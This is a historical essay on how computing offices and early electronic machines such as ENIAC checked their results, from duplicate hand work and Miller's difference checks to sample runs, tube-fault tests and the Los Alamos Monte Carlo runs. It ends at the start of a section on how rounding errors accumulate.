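# How laboratories learned to trust electronic computers, and what their checks suggest for AI results in science

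## Human computers and the ways of checking a calculation

Before electronic computers came into scientific work in the mid-1940s, people did the calculations, some alone and some in offices with a staff of several hundred. Their job title was "computer", and historians now call them "human computers". They were paid to calculate, usually with a desk calculator and a prepared worksheet. Groups of human computers had existed since the 1750s and had developed ways to decide whether a number was reliable enough to print or act on. Ballistics laboratories, weather services and NASA, the American space agency, started from these methods of checking when they moved their calculations to electronic machines between the 1940s and the 1960s.

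The US Army's proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, did a great deal of calculation to produce firing tables, which gunners used to aim for a given range, shell, charge and weather. During the Second World War its human computers could not keep up, as Bullynck (2015) recounts in *Programming men and machines*. Neither could its differential analyzer, a mechanical calculating machine that was about fifty times faster than a person but less accurate. ENIAC, the electronic computer the Army had ordered, was ready in February 1946. A laboratory with such a machine would soon have more results than its staff could recompute, and it had to decide which ones it could use. That decision depends on what can go wrong in a calculation and which checks detect each kind of error.

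### Stepping a shell through the air

Air resistance slows a shell by an amount that depends on its speed, which changes during the flight. No simple formula gives the whole path for the resistance that armies measured on real shells. During the First World War, the astronomer Forest Ray Moulton brought numerical integration into American ballistics. In this method, a human computer divides the flight into short intervals of time, calculates the acceleration in one interval, uses it to find the shell's new position and speed, and repeats the calculation from there.

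Moulton's equations were x″ = −F·x′ and y″ = −F·y′ − g, with F = G(v)·H(y)/C. The distance along the ground is x, the height is y, and g is gravity. One prime marks a speed and two primes mark an acceleration. G is the resistance that a standard shell meets at speed v, H allows for thinner air higher up, and C depends on the form of the particular shell.

A fall straight down shows the procedure with easier numbers. Suppose that gravity adds 10 metres per second to the speed every second, and that drag takes away 0.01 times the square of the speed. The acceleration is then 10 − 0.01v². The body starts at rest and the computer takes steps of one second:

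| Step | Speed at start | Acceleration | Speed at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 19 | 10 − 3.61 = 6.39 | 25.39 |

For this simple law of drag, calculus gives an exact answer of 23.38 metres per second after three seconds. The worksheet's figure is too high, although every sum in it is right, because each step uses the acceleration from its start, when the body was moving more slowly and met less drag. Using steps of half a second lowers the result to 24.32.

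Moulton's method was better than this because the computer repeated the arithmetic until the figures settled. In a simple version, the computer takes the first step, gets a speed of 10, works out the acceleration at that speed (9), and repeats the step using the average of the starting acceleration and this one. That gives 9.5. The next round gives 9.55 and the one after gives 9.54, which further rounds don't change. The exact speed after one second is 9.68, so repeating the step removed more than half of the error.

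The human computers at Aberdeen did not have to follow this reasoning. In the early 1920s artillery officers turned the method into instructions for two printed forms, a trajectory sheet and a smaller computing sheet. The computer read the two components of speed off the trajectory sheet, looked up their logarithms and squares, added the squares, looked up the total in the G table and the height in the H table, and added logarithms instead of multiplying. Nearly all the work was addition and looking up values. The tables contained the physics, and Bullynck quotes the Aberdeen mathematician L. S. Dederick on the convenience of this: when new experiments changed the resistance function, the computer received a new table "and he proceeds as before." It also meant that the whole office could use a wrong G table and still do every sum correctly.

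### Five sources of error

The most common problem is an arithmetic slip. A tired human computer writes 19² as 341 instead of 361, for example, and the speed after three seconds comes out as 25.59. Machine faults, such as a stuck gear or a vacuum tube that fails briefly or permanently, cause similar errors even when everyone is paying attention.

The instructions can be wrong too. If the worksheet says "speed" where the rule for drag needs "square of the speed", every computer who follows it carefully will arrive at 29.70. Wrong input values have much the same effect. *The Origins of Statistical Computing* (Grier, 2006) describes how computers working for the mathematician H. T. Davis at Indiana University used the wrong values in an optical calculation for a physicist. Davis persuaded the physicist to repeat the experiment with the values the computers had used.

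Rounding and truncation errors occur even when nobody has made a mistake. Rounding error comes from keeping only a limited number of digits. A computer who works in whole numbers rounds the acceleration of 6.39 to 6 and finishes with 25. Truncation error comes from replacing a continuous process with a finite number of steps, and it accounts for the whole gap between 25.39 and 23.38. Shorter steps reduce truncation error but require more steps and therefore more roundings. How those roundings accumulate became a serious question once machines could take thousands of steps.

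Finally, the model may be wrong. The air may not be still, or the figure of 0.01 may not suit the falling body. The calculation could then be correct even though 23.38 is not the body's actual speed.

A laboratory could look for these errors in several ways. It could repeat the calculation, or ask a second person or machine to do it independently. It could solve the same problem by a different method. It could try the procedure on a case with a known answer. The sample run is a test of this kind, using one case that somebody has worked out by other means, such as by hand. The laboratory could also compare the result with observations.

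| Source of error | Repetition | Independent computation, same instructions | Different method | Known answer | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Usually | Usually, unless both slip alike | Nearly always | Only if the slip affects that case | Only if large |
| Machine fault | Passing faults only | Yes, on another machine | Often, even on the same machine | Lasting faults, if the case uses the faulty part | Only if large |
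| Mistake in the instructions | No | No | Yes, with fresh instructions | Yes, if the case uses the wrong instruction | Only if large |
| Rounding or truncation | No | No | Yes, for instance with more digits or shorter steps | Yes, where someone knows the exact answer | Only if large |
| Wrong model | No | No | No, if it solves the same equations | Only if the answer came from measurement | Yes |

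Repeating a calculation is the easiest check to arrange, but it finds the fewest errors. Comparing the result with observation can in principle reveal any error, but it doesn't show the source. If a shell lands fifty metres short, the fault could lie with a human computer, the worksheet or the wind.

Engineers now divide checking into verification and validation. Verification means showing that a calculation correctly carries out the specified method. Validation means showing that the method's results agree with the world well enough for their purpose. Slips, faults and bad instructions fall under verification, and a wrong model falls under validation. Engineers usually count truncation error under verification, though it fits a little awkwardly, because 25.39 is the correct result of using one-second steps but a poor solution of the underlying equation.

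Halley's Comet provided a long-running test of both. *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?* (Hoare, 2005) describes how Alexis-Claude Clairaut, Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute divided up the calculation of its first predicted return. They tested their method on the returns of 1531, 1607 and 1682, which had already been observed. Clairaut then announced that the comet would pass closest to the Sun on 15 April, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March, two days outside the margin. For the 1910 return, a team at the Royal Greenwich Observatory had mechanical calculators and a more accurate method, but their prediction was still nearly three days out. When computers repeated the work after the event, the estimate was still nearly three days out, so the arithmetic was probably not the cause. One suspicion was that the comet's tail was slowing it down. For the return of the 1980s, Donald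 Yeomans of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory allowed for the escaping gas, using all the earlier returns to estimate its effect, and came within five hours. Yeomans also had an electronic computer, so allowing for the gas may not explain all of the improvement.

### Duplicate work and zero checks

Computing offices checked their work mainly by doing calculations twice. The model was the project that Gaspard de Prony organised for the French government in the 1790s, which produced seventeen folio volumes of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, described the arrangement in an open letter of 1822 to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into starting values, and sixty to eighty people, few of whom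 knew more than the first rules of arithmetic, did the additions and subtractions. The skilled calculators then compared two independently computed sets of results.

Swade's *Automatic Computation* recounts that in 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing astronomical tables that two human computers had calculated separately. The work was tedious, and the two sets disagreed so often that Babbage wished aloud for it to be done "by steam". The comparison was revealing errors, as intended. Some later offices made comparison a separate job. *Before computers, there were these humans*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's history of human computers, mentions a supervising computer with the title of comparator, who searched the work for discrepancies.

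The Mathematical Tables Project in New York took the division of labour furthest. It began in 1938 as a relief scheme for unemployed people under the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, its head was Arnold Lowan, a teacher of mathematics and physics. He recruited the mathematician Gertrude Blanch, who became technical director. According to NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*, the planning staff reduced each function to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One group of human computers did the arithmetic and another checked it. In 1940 the project still employed more than 300 computers, half of whom worked with pencil and paper.

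Users found few errors, if any, in the published volumes (28 of them by NSA's count and 37 by NIST's). This is remarkable because most workers in large computing offices were high school graduates who needed a job, according to Amy Shell-Gellasch's review for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). NSA historians attribute the accuracy to Blanch's meticulous organisation, which is plausible given the table above. A second group that follows the same plan will catch slips in the arithmetic but not a mistake in the plan, so the accuracy depended heavily on the planners.

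Doing every calculation twice doubles the work, and some offices found checks within the calculation itself that took less. Mary Clem, who had a high school education and became the lead human computer of the statistical laboratory at Iowa State College, devised what she called zero checks. Wikipedia's article *Mary Clem* defines a zero check as a sum that should equal zero if all the other numbers are right. For example, the numbers 4, 7, 10 and 15 have an average of 9, and their differences from the average are −5, −2, 1 and 6, which add up to zero. A computer who writes −3 instead of −2 gets a total of −1 and knows that something is wrong. The check misses two errors that cancel each other, and it also misses mistakes in copying the data. If the 7 is copied as 17, the average becomes 11.5 and the differences become −7.5, 5.5, −1.5 and 3.5, which still add up to zero.

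### When separate computers agree on a wrong number

Duplicate computation rests on the assumption that two people working separately will seldom make the same mistake. Babbage had doubts about this assumption early on. His letter to Davy mentions a volume of French astronomical tables in which a friend had corrected more than five hundred errors. Babbage wrote that such errors were all the more dangerous because "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the ..."

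The fuller argument is in Dionysius Lardner's *The calculating engine* (1834), an article for the *Edinburgh Review* that some catalogues list under Babbage's name. Lardner was a popular science lecturer, and Babbage supplied much of the technical material. Part of the evidence concerns copying. A comparison of logarithm tables for the national survey of Ireland revealed six errors shared by several apparently independent tables. A wider search found the same six in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in one set printed in Chinese characters. Lardner traced them all to Vlacq's logarithms, published at Gouda in 1628, so checking these tables against one another could not reveal the six errors.

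More strangely, people who had copied nothing sometimes made the same mistake. By Lardner's account, three or more of Prony's computers, working separately, more than once handed in the same wrong number. The two computers who prepared the Astronomical Society's catalogue of stars got the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, agreeing in every figure. Mr Stratford, the head of the Nautical Almanac, examined the catalogue and missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected it, recomputed the position, and got the same wrong answer. He noticed by accident, only when he went through the work a second time, that he had made the same slip as the others. These are shared errors, in which two supposedly independent calculations make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong answer.

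Lardner did not explain why people working separately make the same mistakes, but another example in his article suggests a reason. A comparison of Taylor's logarithm tables of 1792 with an unpublished French manuscript, whose author had not known of Taylor's work, exposed nineteen errors in Taylor. Lardner judged that eighteen of them came from carrying a digit into the next column or failing to carry one. If people make most of their mistakes at the carries, two people doing the same sum are likely to go wrong in the same places. A different method would put the carries elsewhere, which would fit Lardner's advice that the check by separate computers is "still more decisive" when they use different methods.

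These stories have limits as evidence. Swade points out that Lardner's article grew out of a lecture tour of northern English cities, where faulty tables were easier to interest people in than mathematics, and that Babbage's early papers dwell more on the mathematical uses of the engine. Lardner's most quoted figure, more than 3,700 errors in forty volumes of tables, counts errors that the publishers had already acknowledged. None of this undermines the χ Cephei case, which is enough to show that agreement between computers does not prove a result correct. But one case cannot show how often separate computers make the same error, and Lardner gave no count to support his claim that they do so "frequently".

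### Checking by differences

More than a century after Lardner, J. C. P. Miller (1950) also asked, in *Checking by Differences—I*, that a check be independent of the original work in both its method and its figures. The check Miller recommended needs no second computation, because most tables run smoothly from one entry to the next and a single wrong entry breaks the smoothness.

The cubes of the whole numbers make a good example. Subtracting each cube from the next gives the first differences 7, 19, 37 and so on. Doing the same to those gives the second differences 12, 18, 24 and so on. The third differences are all 6, and the fourth are all zero. The table below has an error e in the cube of 6, and each difference is placed midway between the two numbers it comes from.

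| n | Cube | 1st difference | 2nd difference | 3rd difference | 4th difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| | | 7 | | | |
| 2 | 8 | | 12 | | |
| | | 19 | | 6 | |
| 3 | 27 | | 18 | | 0 |
| | | 37 | | 6 | |
| 4 | 64 | | 24 | | e |
| | | 61 | | 6 + e | |
| 5 | 125 | | 30 + e | | −4e |
| | | 91 + e | | 6 − 3e | |
| 6 | 216 + e | | 36 − 2e | | 6e |
| | | 127 − e | | 6 + 3e | |
| 7 | 343 | | 42 + e | | −4e |
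| | | 169 | | 6 − e | |
| 8 | 512 | | 48 | | e |
| | | 217 | | 6 | |
| 9 | 729 | | 54 | | 0 |
| | | 271 | | 6 | |
| 10 | 1000 | | 60 | | |
| | | 331 | | | |
| 11 | 1331 | | | | |

An error e in one entry appears in two first differences with opposite signs, in three second differences as e, −2e, e, and in five fourth differences as e, −4e, 6e, −4e, e. (The multipliers are the binomial coefficients with alternating signs.) Suppose the computer swapped two digits and wrote 261 for 216, so that e is 45. The fourth differences, which should all be zero, now read 0, 45, −180, 270, −180, 45, 0. The largest number, 270, is level with the wrong entry, and dividing it by 6 gives 45, the amount to subtract from that entry.

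Real tables are messier, because most functions are not simple powers and every printed value is rounded. Miller used the word "blunder" only for true mistakes, as distinct from rounding errors, and worked out how large a blunder must be to stand out. Rounding makes each entry wrong by up to half a unit in the last decimal place. Differencing magnifies these errors, and rounding alone can produce a fourth difference as large as 8 units. An isolated blunder of more than about 2.17 units must still show up there. In practice, computers used a stricter rule from L. J. Comrie's long experience with tables and rechecked any fourth difference above 6 units, a size that rounding produces roughly once in a hundred entries. Miller's own demonstration contains the most common kind of slip, 1.27857 in place of 1.27875 for the logarithm of 19. The fifth differences beside it, −180, 182 and −89, are close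 to the ratio −10, 10, −5 that a single blunder produces, and they give the right correction of 18 units.

The same table also works in reverse. From the starting numbers 1, 7, 12 and 6, a computer can rebuild all the cubes by addition alone, and Babbage's difference engine was a machine for doing this. Babbage saw that one calculation by hand could check a whole page of the engine's work. Somebody calculates the last number on the page in advance, and if the engine arrives at that number, "the whole page must be correct", because each entry depends on the one before. "Must" is a little strong, since two errors could cancel, and a number could be right on the wheels and wrong in print.

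A major weakness of differencing is that it detects irregularities and can miss errors that change smoothly from one entry to the next. If every cube in the table is too large by 5, the first differences and all the higher ones are unchanged. If the planner gave the computers n³ + n to work out when the customer wanted n³, the fourth differences are still zero. Taylor's tables contained six successive sines that were all ten units too small in the last place, because one neglected carry had passed from entry to entry. Differencing would show a disturbance only at the two ends of that run. Lardner describes a worse case in the *Opus Palatinum*, a great collection of trigonometric tables from 1596. The last nine figures of its first cotangent were wrong, and the error shrank so gradually that it disappeared only on the eighty-sixth page. People across Europe used the book for years before anyone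 noticed.

Miller likewise warned that a table could pass the test and still contain systematic blunders. Truncation error usually varies smoothly, so it can pass too. The speeds on the worksheet for the falling body, 0, 10, 19 and 25.39, run about as evenly as the exact ones, 0, 9.68, 17.70 and 23.38. Differencing them would not reveal that the last is two metres per second too high. To find that error, the computer had to repeat the calculation from the start with steps half as long.

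## Ballistics laboratories and Los Alamos, 1942–1955

In 1942 the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen opened a computing branch at the Moore School, the University of Pennsylvania's electrical engineering school in Philadelphia. Late in the war about eighty women and three men worked there, mostly on firing tables. Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC* collects first-hand accounts from women who worked in the branch or later on ENIAC. The accounts describe two shifts a day, six days a week, with the evening shift taking over any trajectory the day shift had not finished.

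The branch also used a differential analyzer, a machine that represented each quantity in the equations by a rotating shaft and its value by the number of turns. Gears added quantities, and devices called integrators calculated speed from acceleration, or distance from speed. When a function had no formula, an operator entered it by guiding a pointer along a drawn curve. *Preparation of Problems for the BRL Calculating Machines* (Harrison, Holberton and Lotkin, 1949) gives the analyzer's accuracy as three or four digits. Lila Todd, who supervised one of the shifts, taught new human computers to work to ten places.

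Todd recalled that the analyzer produced trajectories, while people with desk calculators produced the more complicated firing tables. Dividing the work this way differs from parallel running, in which an organisation does the same live work by the old and new methods for a period and compares the results.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, raced people against punched-card machines it had ordered from IBM. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled how the staff prepared for the machines. A room of women with desk calculators went through the planned procedure, each doing one operation, such as cubing a number, and passing the card on. This exposed mistakes in the procedure before there was a machine to run it on. Together, the women also worked as fast as the staff expected the machines to. Once the machines were working, the two groups held a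 contest. Feynman's colleague Nicholas Metropolis remembered that they stayed level for about two days, until the people tired and the machines drew ahead. The rehearsal was a more useful check than the contest, which measured speed, because the machines would have carried out any mistakes left in the procedure.

### A trajectory worked out the way ENIAC would do it

In 1945 the Aberdeen laboratory chose six of its human computers to operate and program ENIAC. There was no manual, so they learned how the machine worked from diagrams and from the engineers. That autumn they began preparing the trajectory calculation, but they couldn't properly test their work on ENIAC because it was still unfinished. Two of the six, Marlyn Wescoff and Ruth Lichterman, calculated a test trajectory by hand, "exactly the way the ENIAC was to do it", according to their colleague Jean Jennings.

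They needed to be that exact because, if the hand calculation and the machine had used steps of different lengths, their answers would have differed, as they did for the falling body, even though nobody had made a mistake. With identical steps, the programmers could compare every intermediate figure and see where an error entered. But the two calculations then shared the same truncation error and any mistake in the formulas.

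Jennings and Betty Snyder programmed ENIAC to calculate a shell's trajectory for the machine's public demonstration in February 1946. They had checked the program many times and believed it was perfect. The night before the demonstration, it ran correctly except that it didn't stop when the shell reached the ground. They searched for the cause until about two in the morning but couldn't find it. Snyder worked it out overnight, came in and changed one switch. The mistake was easy to notice because the calculated path continued below ground. If a wrong switch had shortened the range by one per cent, the programmers would have needed something like the test trajectory to detect the error.

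### Rules for bringing a problem to a machine

By 1949 the laboratory had four kinds of large calculating machine: ENIAC, a relay computer from Bell Telephone Laboratories, two relay calculators from IBM, and the differential analyzer. (A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes mechanically.) That September, Harrison and colleagues wrote their note for people who wanted to bring problems to these machines. They began by explaining that a machine carried out arithmetic in an order that a person had laid down, and did not "solve" a problem in the usual sense. It could choose between two sequences only if someone had given it a rule, so whoever brought the problem had to devise the method.

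The method then had to meet three conditions. It had to be reducible to addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots and values from tables. It had to fit the machine's capacity for digits, stored numbers and instructions. It also had to be economical, which ruled out a good deal of work. Writing the instructions took several days, and setting up and testing took several hours, so using a machine was worthwhile only if it would repeat the same operations many times with different numbers. The note called hand computing "unquestionably cheaper" for methods without such repetition. A job that would occupy a large staff for several months might suit ENIAC, but a non-repetitive job of a few hours was unsuitable for any machine.

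The worked example in the note is surprisingly large for a job that Harrison and colleagues would rather have given to people. It tabulates the integral from 0 to x of φ(t)/∛(100 − at), where φ is a function known only from a table of measurements. With about 100 values of x for each of about 50 values of a, the resulting table would have some 5,000 entries. The authors estimated the machine time as follows.

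| | ENIAC | Bell relay computer | IBM relay calculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication | 0.012 seconds | 1 second | 0.2 seconds |
| One entry in the table | Several seconds | Several minutes | About a minute |
| Whole job, with set-up, testing and delays | Two 24-hour days | Two weeks around the clock | Two 40-hour weeks |

They still recommended a machine only if the laboratory could not find enough human computers to finish in time. The job needed only six digits for most quantities. People could look up φ directly and take cube roots from printed tables, while a machine had to calculate each root by repeated approximation. The machine's one clear advantage in quality was that it would round every number the same way, which is hard to achieve with a room full of people. If the problem had a second varying quantity and needed 2,500 runs instead of 50, ENIAC would become the right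 choice.

Anyone whose problem went to a machine had to supply a sample run "computed by other means" before set-up and testing could start. Harrison and colleagues gave a sample run for their example, with a = 0.3. At x = 0.1, the quantity under the cube root, Y, is 99.97. The procedure starts with an estimate Z of 1/∛Y and repeatedly replaces Z with (2YZ³ + 1)/(3YZ²) until the change is negligible.

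| Quantity | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Z at the start | 0.215443 | 0.215465 |
| YZ | 21.5378 | 21.5400 |
| YZ² | 4.64017 | 4.64112 |
| YZ³ | 0.999692 | 0.999999 |
| 3YZ² | 13.9205 | 13.9234 |
| 2YZ³ + 1 | 2.99938 | 2.99999 |
| New Z | 0.215465 | 0.215464 |
| Change in Z | 0.000022 | 0.000001 |

Multiplying the final Z by φ(0.1), which is 1.0025, gives 0.216003. The same calculation gives 0.215443 at x = 0 and 0.217793 at x = 0.2. Weighted sums of these three values give integrals of 0.02156 up to x = 0.1 and 0.04324 up to x = 0.2. If the coder (the person who turned the method into machine instructions) had entered a 2 instead of the 3 in 3YZ², the machine's first new Z would be about 0.323, and anyone checking it against the table could quickly see which line was wrong.

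The authors thought three values were enough because working them out used every formula at least once. They noted that the sample run checked the coding and the set-up but not the machine, which the laboratory's staff tested in other ways. Three values from one corner of the table also could not show how large the numbers would grow elsewhere, and anyone checking that had to work out the rest of the run.

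The size of the numbers mattered because on ENIAC and the IBM calculators the coder fixed the position of the decimal point in advance, so a number that grew larger than expected lost its leading digits. Homé McAllister, who joined the ENIAC staff after the war, described such a case to Fritz. A program that processed tracking measurements of a V-2 missile suddenly began to give erratic results. After some searching, the staff found that the missile had flown much higher than they had been told to expect. They added new branches to the program to fix the problem, which a sample run with typical heights would not have revealed.

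### Testing the machine itself

Many experts had doubted that ENIAC could work. In a conversation published in *50 Years of Army Computing* (Bergin, 2000), Herman Goldstine, the Army's officer on the project, recalled that electrical engineers at MIT had called a machine with 18,000 vacuum tubes "preposterous". To reduce failures, J. Presper Eckert, the chief engineer, ran components below their rated levels, and the engineers ran new tubes for 100 hours before using them so that weak ones would fail early. Even so, Harry Huskey, a mathematician on the project, remembered that finding one bad tube could take two days.

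A change in how ENIAC was programmed made a more systematic search for faults possible. At first the staff programmed the machine by plugging in cables and setting switches all over it. Clippinger (1948), in *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC*, described a system in which the cables stayed in place. The staff entered a program as a list of two-digit numbers on the switches of the function tables, three units designed to hold tables of numerical values. Changing to a new problem would take about an hour instead of a day. The same switches could also hold a program written only to look for faults.

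The U.S. Army's text of *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* includes a program, dated 10 March 1948, that tested one unit after another and punched any errors on cards.

| Unit | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Function tables | Read a stored number 1,000 times, add up the readings, shift the total three places and subtract the correct number; repeat for the next number | About 15 minutes |
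| Multiplier | Read about 120 cards, each with two numbers and their product; do each multiplication 100 times and compare | About 1 minute |
| Divider and square-rooter | Do divisions and a square root | No time given |
| Accumulators, which stored and added numbers | Send −1 through each of 14 accumulators 1,000 times and compare what comes out with the original | About 5 minutes |
| Constant transmitter, which supplied numbers from cards | Send −1 repeatedly and check the total; then add long numbers to their negatives and check for zero | A few seconds, then about 10 minutes |

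The number −1 was a demanding test for ENIAC. The machine stored a negative number by subtracting its absolute value from ten billion, so −1 became 9,999,999,999. It sent each digit between units as a series of pulses, nine for a nine, so sending −1 put the maximum number of pulses on every digit wire at once. When a tube failed, the pattern of errors on the cards usually narrowed the fault down to 10 or 20 tubes. The staff could replace all of them, restart the machine and examine the old ones later.

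So much repetition was needed because some tubes failed only occasionally. Clippinger mentions borderline failures in which a tube goes wrong once in a hundred to a thousand times. A dead tube gives a wrong result whenever the machine uses it, so one use is enough to reveal it. But if a tube fails at random once in a thousand uses, a test that uses it a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, and one that uses it a thousand times still has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The same tube could ruin any long calculation, since ENIAC at full speed did 5,000 additions a second.

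Faults caused by borderline tubes were also harder to fix. After replacing a dead tube, the staff could run the test again, and a clean result confirmed that they had found the right one. A clean result was weaker evidence when the fault came from a borderline tube, because that tube might still be in the machine and have happened to work during the test.

The whole test took about 30 minutes to run. Clippinger reckoned that four people would need another 30 minutes to set 3,600 switches for it and then set them back for the interrupted problem. A test that found nothing wrong would take between an hour and an hour and a half in total, on a machine that ran for an average of only a few hours between failures. Resetting the switches could also introduce mistakes. As a partial remedy, the staff compared the instructions on the switches with a copy on punched cards before restarting. A shorter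 test for major defects needed only about 30 lines of the function tables, and the staff could often leave it in place throughout a problem and run it every few hours.

Under the earlier system of cables, the cleaners' mops sometimes knocked a cable out, and the cleaners, trying to help, plugged it into any free socket. The machine would then carry out different instructions, but no fault test would have caught the change because every unit still worked. A sample run could reveal it if somebody ran it again after the cleaning.

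### Two hours of production a week

ENIAC moved to Aberdeen in early 1947 and started up again at the end of July, but it performed poorly at first. Haigh and Priestley report in *Working on ENIAC*, a set of slides, that in December 1947 it did two hours of production work a week. Setting up and testing problems took 17 per cent of the time, and checking, diagnosing and fixing hardware took 49 per cent. Clippinger supports the last figure, writing that the staff were testing ENIAC "about half of the time". His report is dated July 1948, but the remark may well describe the previous winter, because the report sets out a version of the new code that the laboratory had dropped by April. Power failures were part of the trouble. There were nine in November and December 1947, and a single failure could spoil four or five tubes.

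Frank Grubbs, a mathematical analyst at the laboratory who became known for his statistical tests for outliers, used three weeks of machine time before getting any useful output. Haigh and Priestley list the causes: intermittent faults, failing power supplies, hardware upgrades, preparations for a visit by the Secretary of the Army, an error in the mathematics, and irreproducible results. The staff must have repeated at least some runs to know that results were irreproducible. Repetition would have exposed the intermittent faults but not the error in the mathematics.

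ENIAC abruptly became more reliable in the spring of 1948. Metropolis had come to Aberdeen to install the new programming system and run a calculation for Los Alamos. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, followed the events in the operators' log book. The first production run was on 17 April, but faults returned at once, and on 23 April the operators recorded no progress and suggested that the machine needed "a major overhaul or something drastic". On 28 April Metropolis slowed the clock, which set the pace for every unit, from 100,000 pulses a second to 60,000. From then on the machine normally ran reliably, and the calculation was complete by 10 May.

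The slower clock made each operation take two-thirds longer, and by Clippinger's estimate the new programming system had already made ENIAC about six times slower. But ENIAC had been doing only two hours of useful work a week, so even a slower machine could produce more if it ran more reliably. Clippinger had predicted that easier testing might increase output despite the slower computing. John von Neumann, the mathematician who planned the Los Alamos calculation, wrote that ENIAC had been productive for half of ten sixteen-hour days, or about eighty hours.

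The old speed of 100,000 pulses a second remained useful as a test. Harry Reed, who worked on ENIAC at Aberdeen, recalled in a conversation published by Bergin that going much above 70,000 led to trouble. The staff ran the machine at 100,000 only early in the week, to see whether everything was working, and then turned it down. This was a good way to find borderline tubes. A component that fails once in a thousand uses at normal speed will probably fail more often under strain, so a short test is more likely to find it. A machine that passes at the higher speed also has some margin at the lower one.

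### A relay computer that checked itself

Harrison and colleagues described the Bell relay computer as "completely self-checking throughout" and designed to run unattended for long periods. It used seven relays for each decimal digit, two in one group and five in another, and exactly one relay in each group was supposed to be closed. If a relay stuck or failed to close, the number of closed relays was wrong and the machine stopped. ENIAC had no such check on every digit, so a bad tube could go on producing wrong figures until the next test.

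Goldstine remembered the relay machines as considerably less reliable than ENIAC and "always in trouble", because their mechanical parts kept failing. He was recalling this fifty years later, and he had championed ENIAC and left for Princeton in 1946. His account is also compatible with the 1949 note's description, because a machine that stops at each fault it detects will seem troublesome to the people waiting for it, even if the numbers it prints are nearly always right. The idle time on such a machine is easy to see, whereas some faults on ENIAC produced wrong results that somebody had to find.

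The laboratory ran different problems on its two complete units of the Bell computer. It could have run each problem on both, as earlier computing offices had done with people, but Harrison and colleagues wrote that the two systems "are not used to check each other". This seems sensible, because running every problem twice would have halved the output and mostly caught temporary faults that the relays already detected. The second unit would also have read the same instruction tapes, so it would have repeated any mistake the coder had punched in them. To check the tapes, the laboratory required a sample run for the Bell computer, as it did for ENIAC.

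### Neutrons followed by chance

The calculation that Metropolis ran in April 1948 was harder to check than a trajectory. Los Alamos wanted to know how quickly neutrons multiply as a nuclear weapon begins to explode. Physicists could work out the chance that a single neutron would hit a nucleus, bounce off, escape or set off a fission, but they could not solve the equations for the whole population. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, reconstructs the method that von Neumann and colleagues used instead. ENIAC followed individual imaginary neutrons, used random numbers to decide what happened to each, and recorded the outcomes on punched cards. The technique is called Monte Carlo because it relies on chance.

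Each stage of the calculation started with 100 cards, one for each neutron. ENIAC used a random choice to calculate how far the neutron would travel before a collision, and checked whether it would first enter another material or reach the end of the stage. If the neutron collided, another random choice decided the type of collision. A fission produced new neutrons, which the machine also followed. At the end of the stage, the operators sorted the cards and copied or discarded some to bring the number back to 100. They worked through 160 stages for seven problems and produced more than 20,000 cards.

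Nobody could work out the final result by hand in advance, and two correct runs with different random numbers would give slightly different answers. But the numbers only looked random, because ENIAC produced each one by squaring the last and keeping the middle digits. With four digits, for example, 1234 squared is 01522756, and the next number is 5227. The same starting number always gave the same sequence, so a person with a desk calculator could follow one neutron through the program and predict exactly what the machine should do.

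The programmers checked the code in roughly this way. Klara von Neumann, who had little formal training in mathematics and became the project's main programmer, wrote out the autumn 1948 version by hand, in 28 pages and about 840 instructions. The margins of many sections show typical values and the result of each instruction, which together trace what the machine would do. A program like this needs several traces, because absorbed and scattered neutrons pass through different instructions. The 1949 note's rule of using each formula once is adequate for a calculation without branches. For programs that branched, McAllister told Fritz, the ENIAC staff wrote test runs on paper to cover every branch, and looked for the reason whenever the machine took a branch they did not expect. They prepared these tests with desk calculators, which sometimes broke down too.

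The spring calculations mainly tested the technique. Haigh and colleagues found that hardware problems delayed the calculations far more than programming mistakes did, even though this was the first program anyone had run in the new style. The autumn calculations dealt with actual weapon designs and produced about 100,000 cards in three weeks. In November, von Neumann wrote that ENIAC had "functioned marvelously".

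In February 1949 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote to von Neumann from Los Alamos that the electronic computation of Problem No. 4, one of the autumn problems, was wrong. Metropolis had worked out which problem was affected, and they would have to run it again. The calculation concerned a bomb core made of uranium hydride. The error had occurred even though the code had been traced on paper and the machine was running well, and Ulam's letter came about three months after the run ended. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, complained in a progress report that ENIAC was still at "an experimental stage" for serious work on the project. Even so, staff from Los Alamos and Argonne, another nuclear laboratory, brought at least three more Monte Carlo calculations to ENIAC at Aberdeen in 1949 and 1950, before they had faster computers.

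## Rounding errors and program mistakes, 1943–1965

Running a program twice reveals only temporary machine faults, because a computer that is working properly repeats the same rounding errors and the same programming mistakes. As hardware improved, two runs agreed more often, and their agreement became weaker evidence that the answer was right. Laboratories needed other ways to deal with rounding errors and faulty programs.

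### How rounding errors add up

A machine that keeps ten decimals rounds each new result to the nearest unit in the tenth place, so each rounding is wrong by at most half a unit. If the errors are spread evenly between −½ and +½, their typical size (the root mean square) is 1/√12, or about 0.29 of a unit. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of their number. After 10,000 steps, the typical total is 100 × 0.29, or about 29 units. If every error were half a unit in the same direction, the total would be 5,000 units.

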